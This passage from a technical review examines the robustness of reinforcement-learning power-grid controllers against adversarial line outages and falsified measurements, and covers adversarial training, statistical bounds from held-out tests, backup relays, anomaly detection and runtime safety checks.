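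An adversary can also change the grid while the measurements stay accurate. In *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021) trained an opponent to disconnect lines on grids run by winning controllers from Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of competitions in which a program keeps a simulated grid running by switching connections and adjusting generators every five minutes. The task is congestion management, not emergency stability control, and the simulator does not model the seconds after a line trips.

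The opponent could disconnect one line every 50 steps, chosen from about a sixth of the lines. Pan and colleagues excluded lines whose loss caused an immediate blackout. One winning controller normally kept a grid based on the 118-bus network running for 738 of 864 steps. It lasted 55 steps with random disconnections and 35 with the trained opponent, so most of the damage came from losing lines at all, and the choice of line added comparatively little. Another winner normally lasted all 864 steps, but only 104 with random disconnections and 7 with the trained opponent.

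A controller that performs better in normal operation isn't necessarily more robust. Pan and colleagues compared several controllers on one grid. Without an opponent, the best controller survived 790 steps and a weaker one survived 451. Against an opponent trained on the best controller, the best survived 18 steps and the weaker one 98. That opponent had an advantage against the controller it was trained on, but the best controller also got a lower reward than the weaker one against an opponent trained on a third, much simpler controller.

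### Checking measurements before the controller uses them

Control centers already check their measurements for bad data. They estimate the state of the grid from all available readings, calculate what each sensor should show in that state, and flag readings that differ too much from these values. For example, if a substation with no losses receives 100 megawatts and sends out 60 on one line and 40 on another, a reading of 70 on the first line makes the measured outflow exceed the inflow by 10 megawatts.

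The check works best for one large error among many sound readings, and less well for small errors or false readings that agree with each other. Dini and colleagues write that such methods cannot be certain to detect every falsification, but are more likely to catch large changes. *Impact Analysis of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Wide-Area Microgrid Control* (2025) reports the same pattern in simulations. Subtle manipulation significantly degraded a learned controller while evading conventional monitoring. Large sensor errors left operators with no view of the system but were easier to detect.

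The check is harder during an emergency because its calculation needs the current network topology, and a line may have tripped half a second ago. True readings would then disagree with the outdated model, and the check could reject readings that the controller needs to respond to the emergency.

Another approach compares each reading with recent ones. Wan and colleagues tested two simple versions, assuming that false data mainly affect the newest reading and that true readings change little over a short time. Both versions find the stored reading that differs most from the newest one. The first then replaces the newest reading with the stored one, and the second swaps the two. The table gives average rewards for the SAC controller.

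| False data | No defense | Replace newest reading | Swap readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2,301 | −2,415 | −2,415 |
| Five general methods | −7,537 | −6,205 | −5,355 |
| Five methods aimed at preventing shedding | −22,856 | −5,198 | −9,399 |

Against attacks aimed at preventing load shedding, the replacement defense cut the average time below the recovery curve from 35% to 9%, and swapping cut it to 13%. Even with replacement, the average penalty was more than twice as large as with true data. Wan and colleagues report that the defenses made the penalty about 5% larger when the data were true, yet they conclude that the defenses do not weaken normal performance. Recovery was unaffected, so the increase probably came from extra load shedding.

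The assumption that true readings change little fails at the start of a fault. Suppose nine stored readings are 1.0 and the newest, taken just after a short circuit, is 0.75. The stored reading that differs most from the newest is 1.0, so replacing the newest reading with 1.0 removes the only evidence of the fault, and the controller cannot respond until the next step. A one-step delay may not matter much for load shedding, which can take several seconds, but it could matter for a braking resistor.

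Wan and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows about the defense. They argue that such an attacker would have to spread the changes more evenly over the readings, which would make the attack less effective, and that applying the defense only at random steps would make it harder to bypass. Both arguments are plausible, but in their tests the defense gave less protection when it was applied at a smaller share of steps.

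A filter can also correct readings without deciding whether they are false. It predicts the next value from a model and moves the prediction part of the way toward the new measurement. *Data-Assimilation-Assisted Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Control under Load Uncertainty* places such a filter in front of its frozen generator-dispatch policy to limit the harm from uncertain load data. In a simpler experiment with a rule-based controller, the filtered estimates occasionally led to better results than the true loads. The paper attributes this to the controller, which reacts to current demand without planning its use of storage.

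For load shedding, a filter would need a model of voltage recovery, which depends on the same uncertain air-conditioner parameters as the simulator. If the model predicts a quick recovery, the filter may treat true low readings as errors and raise them. Comparing neighboring buses avoids this problem because it doesn't require predicting how the motors will behave.

### Training on falsified measurements

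Designers can also include false data in training, so that the policy learns to act well despite them. This is called adversarial training, and it looks for weights θ that solve

max_θ min_δ J(θ, δ), with every entry of δ between −ε and +ε

The inner minimum corresponds to the most harmful error δ within the limit ε, and the outer maximum corresponds to the policy that performs best against that error. Computing the exact minimum is usually too hard, so training uses an approximation.

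*Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (Chung and Zhang, 2026) applied this to a 123-bus distribution network, where a controller sets inverters, capacitors, transformers and batteries once an hour. It compared a weaker approximation, which chooses the error in a single step, with a stronger one, which refines it over 20 steps. Both allowed voltage readings to be off by up to 0.1 per unit. The table counts violations of the voltage limits over 50 simulated days.

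| Training data | Reward with true data | Violations, weaker false data | Violations, stronger false data |
|---|---|---|---|
| True only | −7.11 | 3,000 | 5,437 |
| With weaker false data | −6.88 | 0 | 257 |
| With stronger false data | −6.73 | 0 | 0 |

Both forms of adversarial training helped a great deal, but the controller trained on the weaker false data still failed in some cases when tested on the stronger data. The controller trained on the stronger data had no violations in either test. However, it made about 40% more switching operations per hour under the weaker false data than under the stronger, and frequent switching wears out equipment.

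An error of 0.1 per unit is as wide as the entire permitted voltage range, 0.95 to 1.05. The controllers of Chung and Zhang may have coped because the false data affected only the voltages. The controllers also received the batteries' charge and the previous settings of all devices, which remained correct, and training may have taught them to rely more on these inputs. A load-shedding controller has few inputs of this kind. The fraction of load still connected shows how much it has already shed, but not whether the voltage has recovered.

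In this study, adversarial training slightly raised the reward with true data. Chung and Zhang suggest that false data made training explore more situations, but the ordinary controller was also a weak baseline, with 650 violations even when all its data were true. Pan and colleagues also found better normal performance after training a competition-winning controller against their line-disconnecting opponent. When tested without an opponent, it survived all 864 steps, compared with 738 before this training. Training against random disconnections for the same time gave only 746, so longer training alone probably does not explain the gain.

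Against the trained opponent, the same controller survived 333 steps (about 28 hours) instead of 46 (about 4 hours). The controller trained against random disconnections survived only 24. Training on random disturbances therefore gave no protection against chosen ones, and even with the best training, the grid failed well before the three days were over. *Real Time Resilient Power System Operation* trains the controller and the opponent together, so that the opponent keeps searching for the worst outages as the controller improves. It reports less unserved energy on 30-bus and 118-bus networks, again for steady-state operation.

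Dini and colleagues retrained three existing controllers that keep frequency and power exchange at their scheduled values in three areas of the 39-bus network. After 1,000 ordinary training episodes, they added 100 episodes in which each controller received measurements with a bounded error, chosen to lower its expected reward. Without this retraining, random errors with a standard deviation of 0.02 in two of one controller's five inputs severely disturbed its area and affected the other two areas. Random noise can thus be harmful when the true signal is close to zero, as it is here because the signal is a deviation from a scheduled value.

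The disturbance also lasted several seconds after the false data stopped, because one of the inputs accumulates past errors. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) proposes measuring these two effects separately. It measures robustness by the loss of stability and reward while observations are disturbed, and resilience by the recovery afterward. A load-shedding controller that stores ten readings could also keep responding to false data for up to a second after the false data stops.

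After retraining, the three controllers limited the frequency deviations even when all three received false data at once. The retraining was meant to prepare them for deliberately chosen errors, but Dini and colleagues tested them only with random ones. Performance with true data stayed close to the original only when the size of the training errors and the number of retraining episodes were suitable. The paper shows this in graphs but does not quantify the remaining loss of performance.

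Training a controller to tolerate larger measurement errors can make it shed load unnecessarily more often. Suppose it must shed load whenever the true voltage is below 0.95, and its training allows for errors of up to 0.01. It then has to shed whenever the reading is below 0.96, so when readings are accurate, it disconnects customers unnecessarily at voltages between 0.95 and 0.96. If training allowed for errors of up to 0.05, it would have to shed at any reading below 1.0, which would often include normal operation.

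In the same example, if the true voltage is 0.94 and an error of 0.03 raises the reading to 0.97, the controller trained for errors of up to 0.01 does nothing. Training against errors of up to ε gives no assurance against larger ones. Chung and Zhang trained and tested with the same limit of 0.1, so their results do not show how quickly performance declines above it. Additional sensors can ease the tradeoff because a controller can compare their readings, but only if some of them are correct.

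Adversarial training also takes more computation, and *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which defended neural networks remained vulnerable to more sophisticated attacks. For load shedding, the extra computation may be moderate if designers choose the errors using only the neural network, because simulating the grid takes most of the training time. Wan and colleagues tested only defenses that alter the inputs, and neither of the 2026 studies covers the seconds after a fault. The most relevant experiment here would train a load-shedding controller adversarially and test it at several error sizes. It would show how much extra load the controller sheds when its data are correct and the error size at which the grid no longer recovers.

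## How much do held-out tests prove, and what takes over when the controller fails?

Tests of a learned controller cover a finite list of scenarios, and a real grid will keep producing new ones. If the controller passes every test, we can put an upper bound on its likely failure rate, but the bound applies only to scenarios drawn the same way as the test scenarios, and it is tight only if there are many independent tests. Both conditions are harder to meet than the size of the published tests suggests.

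### What a clean record proves

Suppose a controller fails in an unknown share p of scenarios. The probability that n independent tests all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large

Showing with 95% confidence that a controller fails less than once in 10,000 scenarios takes about 30,000 independent tests without a failure. If the controller failed more often than that, the probability of seeing at least one failure in those tests would be more than 95%.

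Small tests prove much less, even if the controllers are very reliable. The storage controllers of Al-Refai and colleagues stabilized the grid in all nine trials with unseen faults, which gives a 95% upper bound of 28% on their failure rate. Those trials covered only three faults, at three durations each. If the outcome depended on the fault and not on its duration, there were only three independent tests, and the bound rises to 63%.

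The 56,000 Texas scenarios combine 280 fault buses with 200 power flow cases, so they may not be independent. If they were, and a controller passed them all, the bound on its failure rate would be about 0.005%. If failure depended only on the fault bus, all 200 scenarios at a bus would have the same outcome, leaving 280 independent tests and a bound of about 1%. If it depended only on the power flow case, there would be 200 independent tests and the bound would be 1.5%. These numbers illustrate the method and are not results of the Texas study.

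In practice, failure probably depends on both. A common approximation for the equivalent number of independent tests is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of tests per bus and ρ is the correlation between outcomes at the same bus. With m = 200 and a weak correlation of 0.1, the 56,000 scenarios are worth about 2,700 independent ones, and the bound rises to 0.11%.

Correlation between scenarios also widens the margin of error around a win rate. For the 94.1% in the Texas test, the margin would be about 0.2 percentage points if the scenarios were independent. If the controller won either all or none of the scenarios at each bus, the margin would be almost 3 points.

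The bound also applies only to the kind of scenario tested. The Texas controller shed no load in any of the 2,687 training scenarios that needed no shedding. If those scenarios count as independent tests, the upper bound on its rate of needless shedding is 0.11%. The rate on held-out scenarios was more than twice that bound.

### How the choice of measure changes the verdict

In a hypothetical test of 100 scenarios, a learned controller scores −1,000 in each of 95. In the other five, it fails to restore the voltage and scores −9,000 each time. Relays score −1,500 in each of 98 scenarios and fail in the other two, scoring −6,000 each time. The controller and the relays never fail in the same scenario.

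| Measure | Learned controller | Relays |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | −1,400 | −1,590 |
| Scenarios won | 95% | 5% |
| Scenarios in which the grid recovers | 95% | 98% |
| Worst reward | −9,000 | −6,000 |
| Average reward in the worst 5% | −9,000 | −3,300 |

The learned controller is better on the first two measures and worse on the other three. Its lead in average reward also depends on the penalty for failure. If that penalty were doubled, the learned controller would average −1,850 and the relays −1,710, so the relays would be better on that measure too.

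The share of scenarios in which the grid recovers doesn't measure how many customers lose power, so it should appear with the amount of load shed. The worst reward comes from a single scenario and tends to get worse as the number of tests grows, so it is a poor way to compare studies of different sizes. An average over the worst few percent is steadier, although in a test of 100 scenarios the worst 5% is still only five results.

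Ranking controllers by cost alone can favor a less safe one. In *PowerZooJax*, a benchmark for slower grid problems, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a controller to schedule the generators of a 118-bus network as cheaply as possible. It cut the operating cost to £1.58 million a day, compared with £2.89 million for a rule that starts the cheapest generators first, but its rate of line overloads was 36%. A second controller, trained with penalties for violations, had an overload rate of 6% and cost £3.50 million a day.

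A win rate also depends on how much effort went into the baseline. *Managing power grids through topology actions* (2023) compares a learned controller with a rule-based one for relieving overloaded lines. Two changes to the rules improved the rule-based controller's performance by up to 27%, and it then did about as well as the learned controller. One of the changes favors actions that leave the grid stable after the loss of any one line. Better relay settings might similarly reduce some of the win rates reported for load shedding.

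### What a stronger test would hold out

In most of the load-shedding studies, including the Texas one, each held-out scenario is new but has close relatives in the training set.

In *Archive coverage constrains abstaining retrieval for transient stability screening*, Cerar, Sodin and colleagues (2026) measured how much training cases close in time to the test case can help, using seven months of hourly data from ELES, the Slovenian transmission operator. Their program estimates the critical clearing time for a new operating state from earlier simulations of similar states. When they removed all states within three hours of the new one, the average error rose by 76.7%. The effect depends strongly on the method, since the error of gradient boosting, a standard method that combines many decision trees, rose by only 8.6%. If the Texas team had drawn its training and test cases at random from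 the 1,440 hourly cases available, about a third of the test cases would have been within three hours of a training case.

A stronger test would leave whole groups out of training:

- **Fault types:** train on short circuits and test on generator trips, or on a relay that opens a sound line by mistake.
- **Regions:** leave out every fault in one part of the grid, so that no test fault has a trained neighbor.
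- **Seasons:** train on summer conditions and test on winter ones.
- **Load models:** test with a different mix of motors, or with a feeder model that lets some air conditioners stall while others keep running.
- **Topologies:** leave out all outages on one transmission corridor.

*A unified power-grid representation for reuse across network structures and computational tasks* (2026) goes further by testing an instability predictor on a 39-bus grid that supplied no training labels.

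Tests that hold out whole groups are better at exposing weaknesses than at proving that failures are rare. Suppose designers divided a grid into four regions, left each out of training in turn, and the controller succeeded in all four. The 95% upper confidence bound on the share of regions where it fails would still be 53%, even with thousands of test scenarios in each region.

Recent benchmarks only partly meet these standards. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) contains 39 tasks on networks with 14 to 118 substations. A controller has to keep the grid running for a month in five-minute steps, and its score is the share of the month that the grid survives. Some tasks include random line outages. On the largest network with outages, the best score was 0.28. The published scores are averages over the last 500 training episodes, so they do not measure a generalization gap.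 Marchesini and colleagues recommend that future environments test the loss of each component in turn, or use adversaries tailored to the controller, instead of drawing outages at random.

The benchmark of Pan and colleagues does include conditions outside the training distribution. In the generator-scheduling task, one set of tests cuts line ratings to 85% and another raises demand by 15%. With the lower line ratings, the overload rate rose from 36% to 49% for the cost-only controller and from 6% to 16% for the penalized controller. With the higher demand, the rates rose to 41% and 9%. These tests measure the effect of each change separately, which the Texas test could not do. But both are changes of degree on a familiar network, and each result comes from five training runs with 10 to 50 test episodes per run.

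Both benchmarks calculate steady states, so neither can represent a stalled motor or a slow voltage recovery. *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning for Secure and Stable Power System Operation* (2026) points out that operating points chosen using steady-state calculations may stay within line limits and still violate stability criteria.

Simulators with the necessary dynamics are available. Pan and colleagues list ANDES-Gym, from 2022. Huang and colleagues released GridPACK-Gym, the software for their Texas study, and it can use thousands of processor cores. A benchmark for emergency control would also need a fixed set of held-out scenarios, agreed relay settings and a standard set of measures. The load-shedding studies have mostly chosen their own, which makes their win rates hard to compare.

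### Slower relays as a backup

No test can rule out failure, so a controller in service needs a backup. The Texas scheme of Huang and colleagues keeps the existing UVLS relays but gives them a longer delay. The learned controller acts first, and the relays disconnect load if voltage is still too low when their delay runs out. The training simulator included these relays so the policy could learn to coordinate with them.

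Suppose an ordinary relay trips after 0.5 seconds of low voltage and a backup relay trips after 2 seconds (these settings are invented). If the learned controller does nothing, the backup acts too late to meet the usual standard, which requires voltage to recover to 0.95 per unit within 1.5 seconds. But the backup may still prevent what the reward function treats as failure, a voltage below 0.95 per unit after four seconds.

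The backup relay helps when the controller sheds too little load, whatever the cause. The controller may have misjudged an unfamiliar fault, lost its communication link, or received false readings from distant substations. The relay measures voltage at its own substation, so none of these problems affects it.

A relay can't correct needless shedding, because it can disconnect more load but can't reconnect load that has already been shed. The Texas controller had a separate filter, based on the voltage standard, to block unfavorable or unnecessary actions, but the controller still shed load needlessly in 48 of the held-out scenarios.

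A rule that limits when the learned controller can act may help. Marchesini and colleagues tested one that keeps the controller idle until a line reaches 95% of its capacity. On the 14-bus network, it raised the survival score of a controller trained with PPO from 0.74 to 0.99. A load-shedding controller could similarly wait until local voltage had been low for a set time, but every tenth of a second it waits uses up part of the time allowed for recovery.

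When the learned controller fails, the backup relays' longer delay can make the combined scheme do worse than ordinary relays, which would have acted sooner. The air conditioners closest to the fault will usually have stalled before any controller acts, and they may pull down the voltage in neighboring areas during the delay. If that voltage drops far enough, motors there stall too, and more load has to be shed.

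A learned controller that only partly restores the voltage can also keep the backup relay from acting. If the relay's threshold is 0.85 and the controller raises the voltage to 0.88 and then stops, the relay never acts, and the voltage remains below the standard.

Huang and colleagues do not report how often the backup relays acted in their tests, or in how many of the roughly 2,170 losses a backup would have restored the voltage. Running the held-out scenarios with the learned controller alone, with ordinary relays alone, and with both together would provide these figures.

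### Recognizing unfamiliar conditions

A backup relay responds only after voltage has stayed low. Another approach is to detect unfamiliar conditions and hand over control before the learned controller makes a mistake.

Zhang (2026), in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, did this for hourly scheduling of generators, batteries and other equipment on a local network of 907 buses. The method trains several neural networks to predict the future reward of an action. They tend to agree in familiar conditions, where they had plenty of data, and to disagree elsewhere. Each prediction is a probability distribution, and the measure of disagreement is

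U = (1/B) Σ W²(P_b, P*)

where P_b is one of B predictions, P* is their average, and W is a distance between distributions. If each prediction were a single number, U would be the variance. Predictions of −90, −100 and −110 give a U of about 67, while −100, −300 and −900 give about 116,000. When U exceeds a threshold, an optimization program takes over from the learned controller.

Simpler methods, which measure how far an input lies from the training data, recognized unfamiliar conditions almost as well as the disagreement measure. Given one familiar and one unfamiliar episode, they scored the unfamiliar one higher 97 to 98% of the time, compared with up to 99% for disagreement. They were much worse at predicting harm. The rank correlation between the score and the loss of reward was 0.61 for disagreement and between −0.16 and −0.22 for the simpler methods. Many unfamiliar conditions are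 harmless, so a detector that responds only to novelty will often hand over control for no benefit.

Zhang set the threshold to catch 90% of a separate set of harmful cases. The optimizer then took over in 75.8% of held-out episodes and removed 94.0% of the excess constraint violations in the critical cases. With the threshold set to catch 80%, it took over in 61.5% of episodes and removed 88.0%. Even with the looser setting, the learned controller kept control in less than half of the episodes, in a test that deliberately included many unusual conditions.

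Unlike hourly scheduling, a voltage emergency leaves no time to solve an optimization problem, so the fallback would be a set of relays, which usually perform worse than the learned controller. Faults that need load shedding are also rare, so a poorly calibrated detector might classify most of them as unfamiliar and switch the controller off when it would be most useful.

Operators could do part of the check before a fault, when they have minutes to compare the current topology and load with the training set. Such a check can be hard to pass, as the Slovenian data show. Cerar and colleagues' program gives an estimate only if its archive contains a state with exactly the same lines in service. When the archive grew every hour, 59.37% of states had an earlier match, but when it was frozen at a given date, at most 2.84% of later states had one. The grid went through 1,785 line configurations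 in seven months, and 1,049 of them appeared in only one hourly state. Coverage was almost complete on a synthetic 39-bus dataset, but the lines in that dataset never switched.

Like the frozen archive, a policy trained once would be out of service nearly all the time under a rule requiring an exact topology match. A looser rule could accept similar topologies, but designers would first have to test how similar they must be. No check made before the fault would detect an unfamiliar mix of motors.

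### Checking each action before it takes effect

A third approach tests the controller's proposed action instead of its inputs. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026), a safety check briefly simulates each action before it is carried out and replaces any that would overload a line. On a 14-bus network with a forced line outage, an ordinary learned controller failed within 50 steps on average, while one that combined a two-level policy with the safety check survived all 200 steps. The test covered only 20 episodes, so even with no failures the upper bound on the failure rate is 14%.

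In normal conditions, a simpler controller with the check survived an average of 187.6 out of 200 steps, so some episodes still ended early, even though Malik describes the check as enforcing safety regardless of how good the policy is. An action can be safe in a short simulation and still leave the grid in a state that later actions cannot fix.

This limitation matters more for load shedding. A controller that sheds too little may cause no visible harm in the next tenth of a second, so the check would have to simulate several seconds of recovery. Current simulations of large grids are far too slow to do this within the 0.1 seconds between actions. The check would also rely on the same uncertain motor parameters as training.

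Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, replace the simulation with a mathematical proof. Their neural controller regulates the voltage of a solar inverter in a microgrid, with a conventional controller as backup. They construct a function h(x) that is negative in every unsafe state x. If the conventional controller takes over while h is positive, h can never fall below zero. Every 3.2 milliseconds, the program predicts what h will be one step later if the neural controller's proposed action is taken, then subtracts the largest possible prediction error. If the result is zero or less, the conventional controller takes over.

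To test the switch, Damare and colleagues used a deliberately bad controller that kept raising the voltage. Over 100 runs, the switch happened on average about three steps, or 9 milliseconds, before the voltage would have crossed its limit, so the method intervened in time but not much earlier than necessary.

The proof requires equations for the whole system and a backup controller that provably keeps it safe. The microgrid had at most three power sources, while a transmission grid has thousands of buses and uncertain motor parameters. UVLS relays also come with no proof that they keep the grid safe. The method assumes that the system starts in a state from which the backup can keep it within its limits. A load-shedding emergency begins with the voltage already outside those limits, so the proof would have to show that the relays can bring the voltage back in time.
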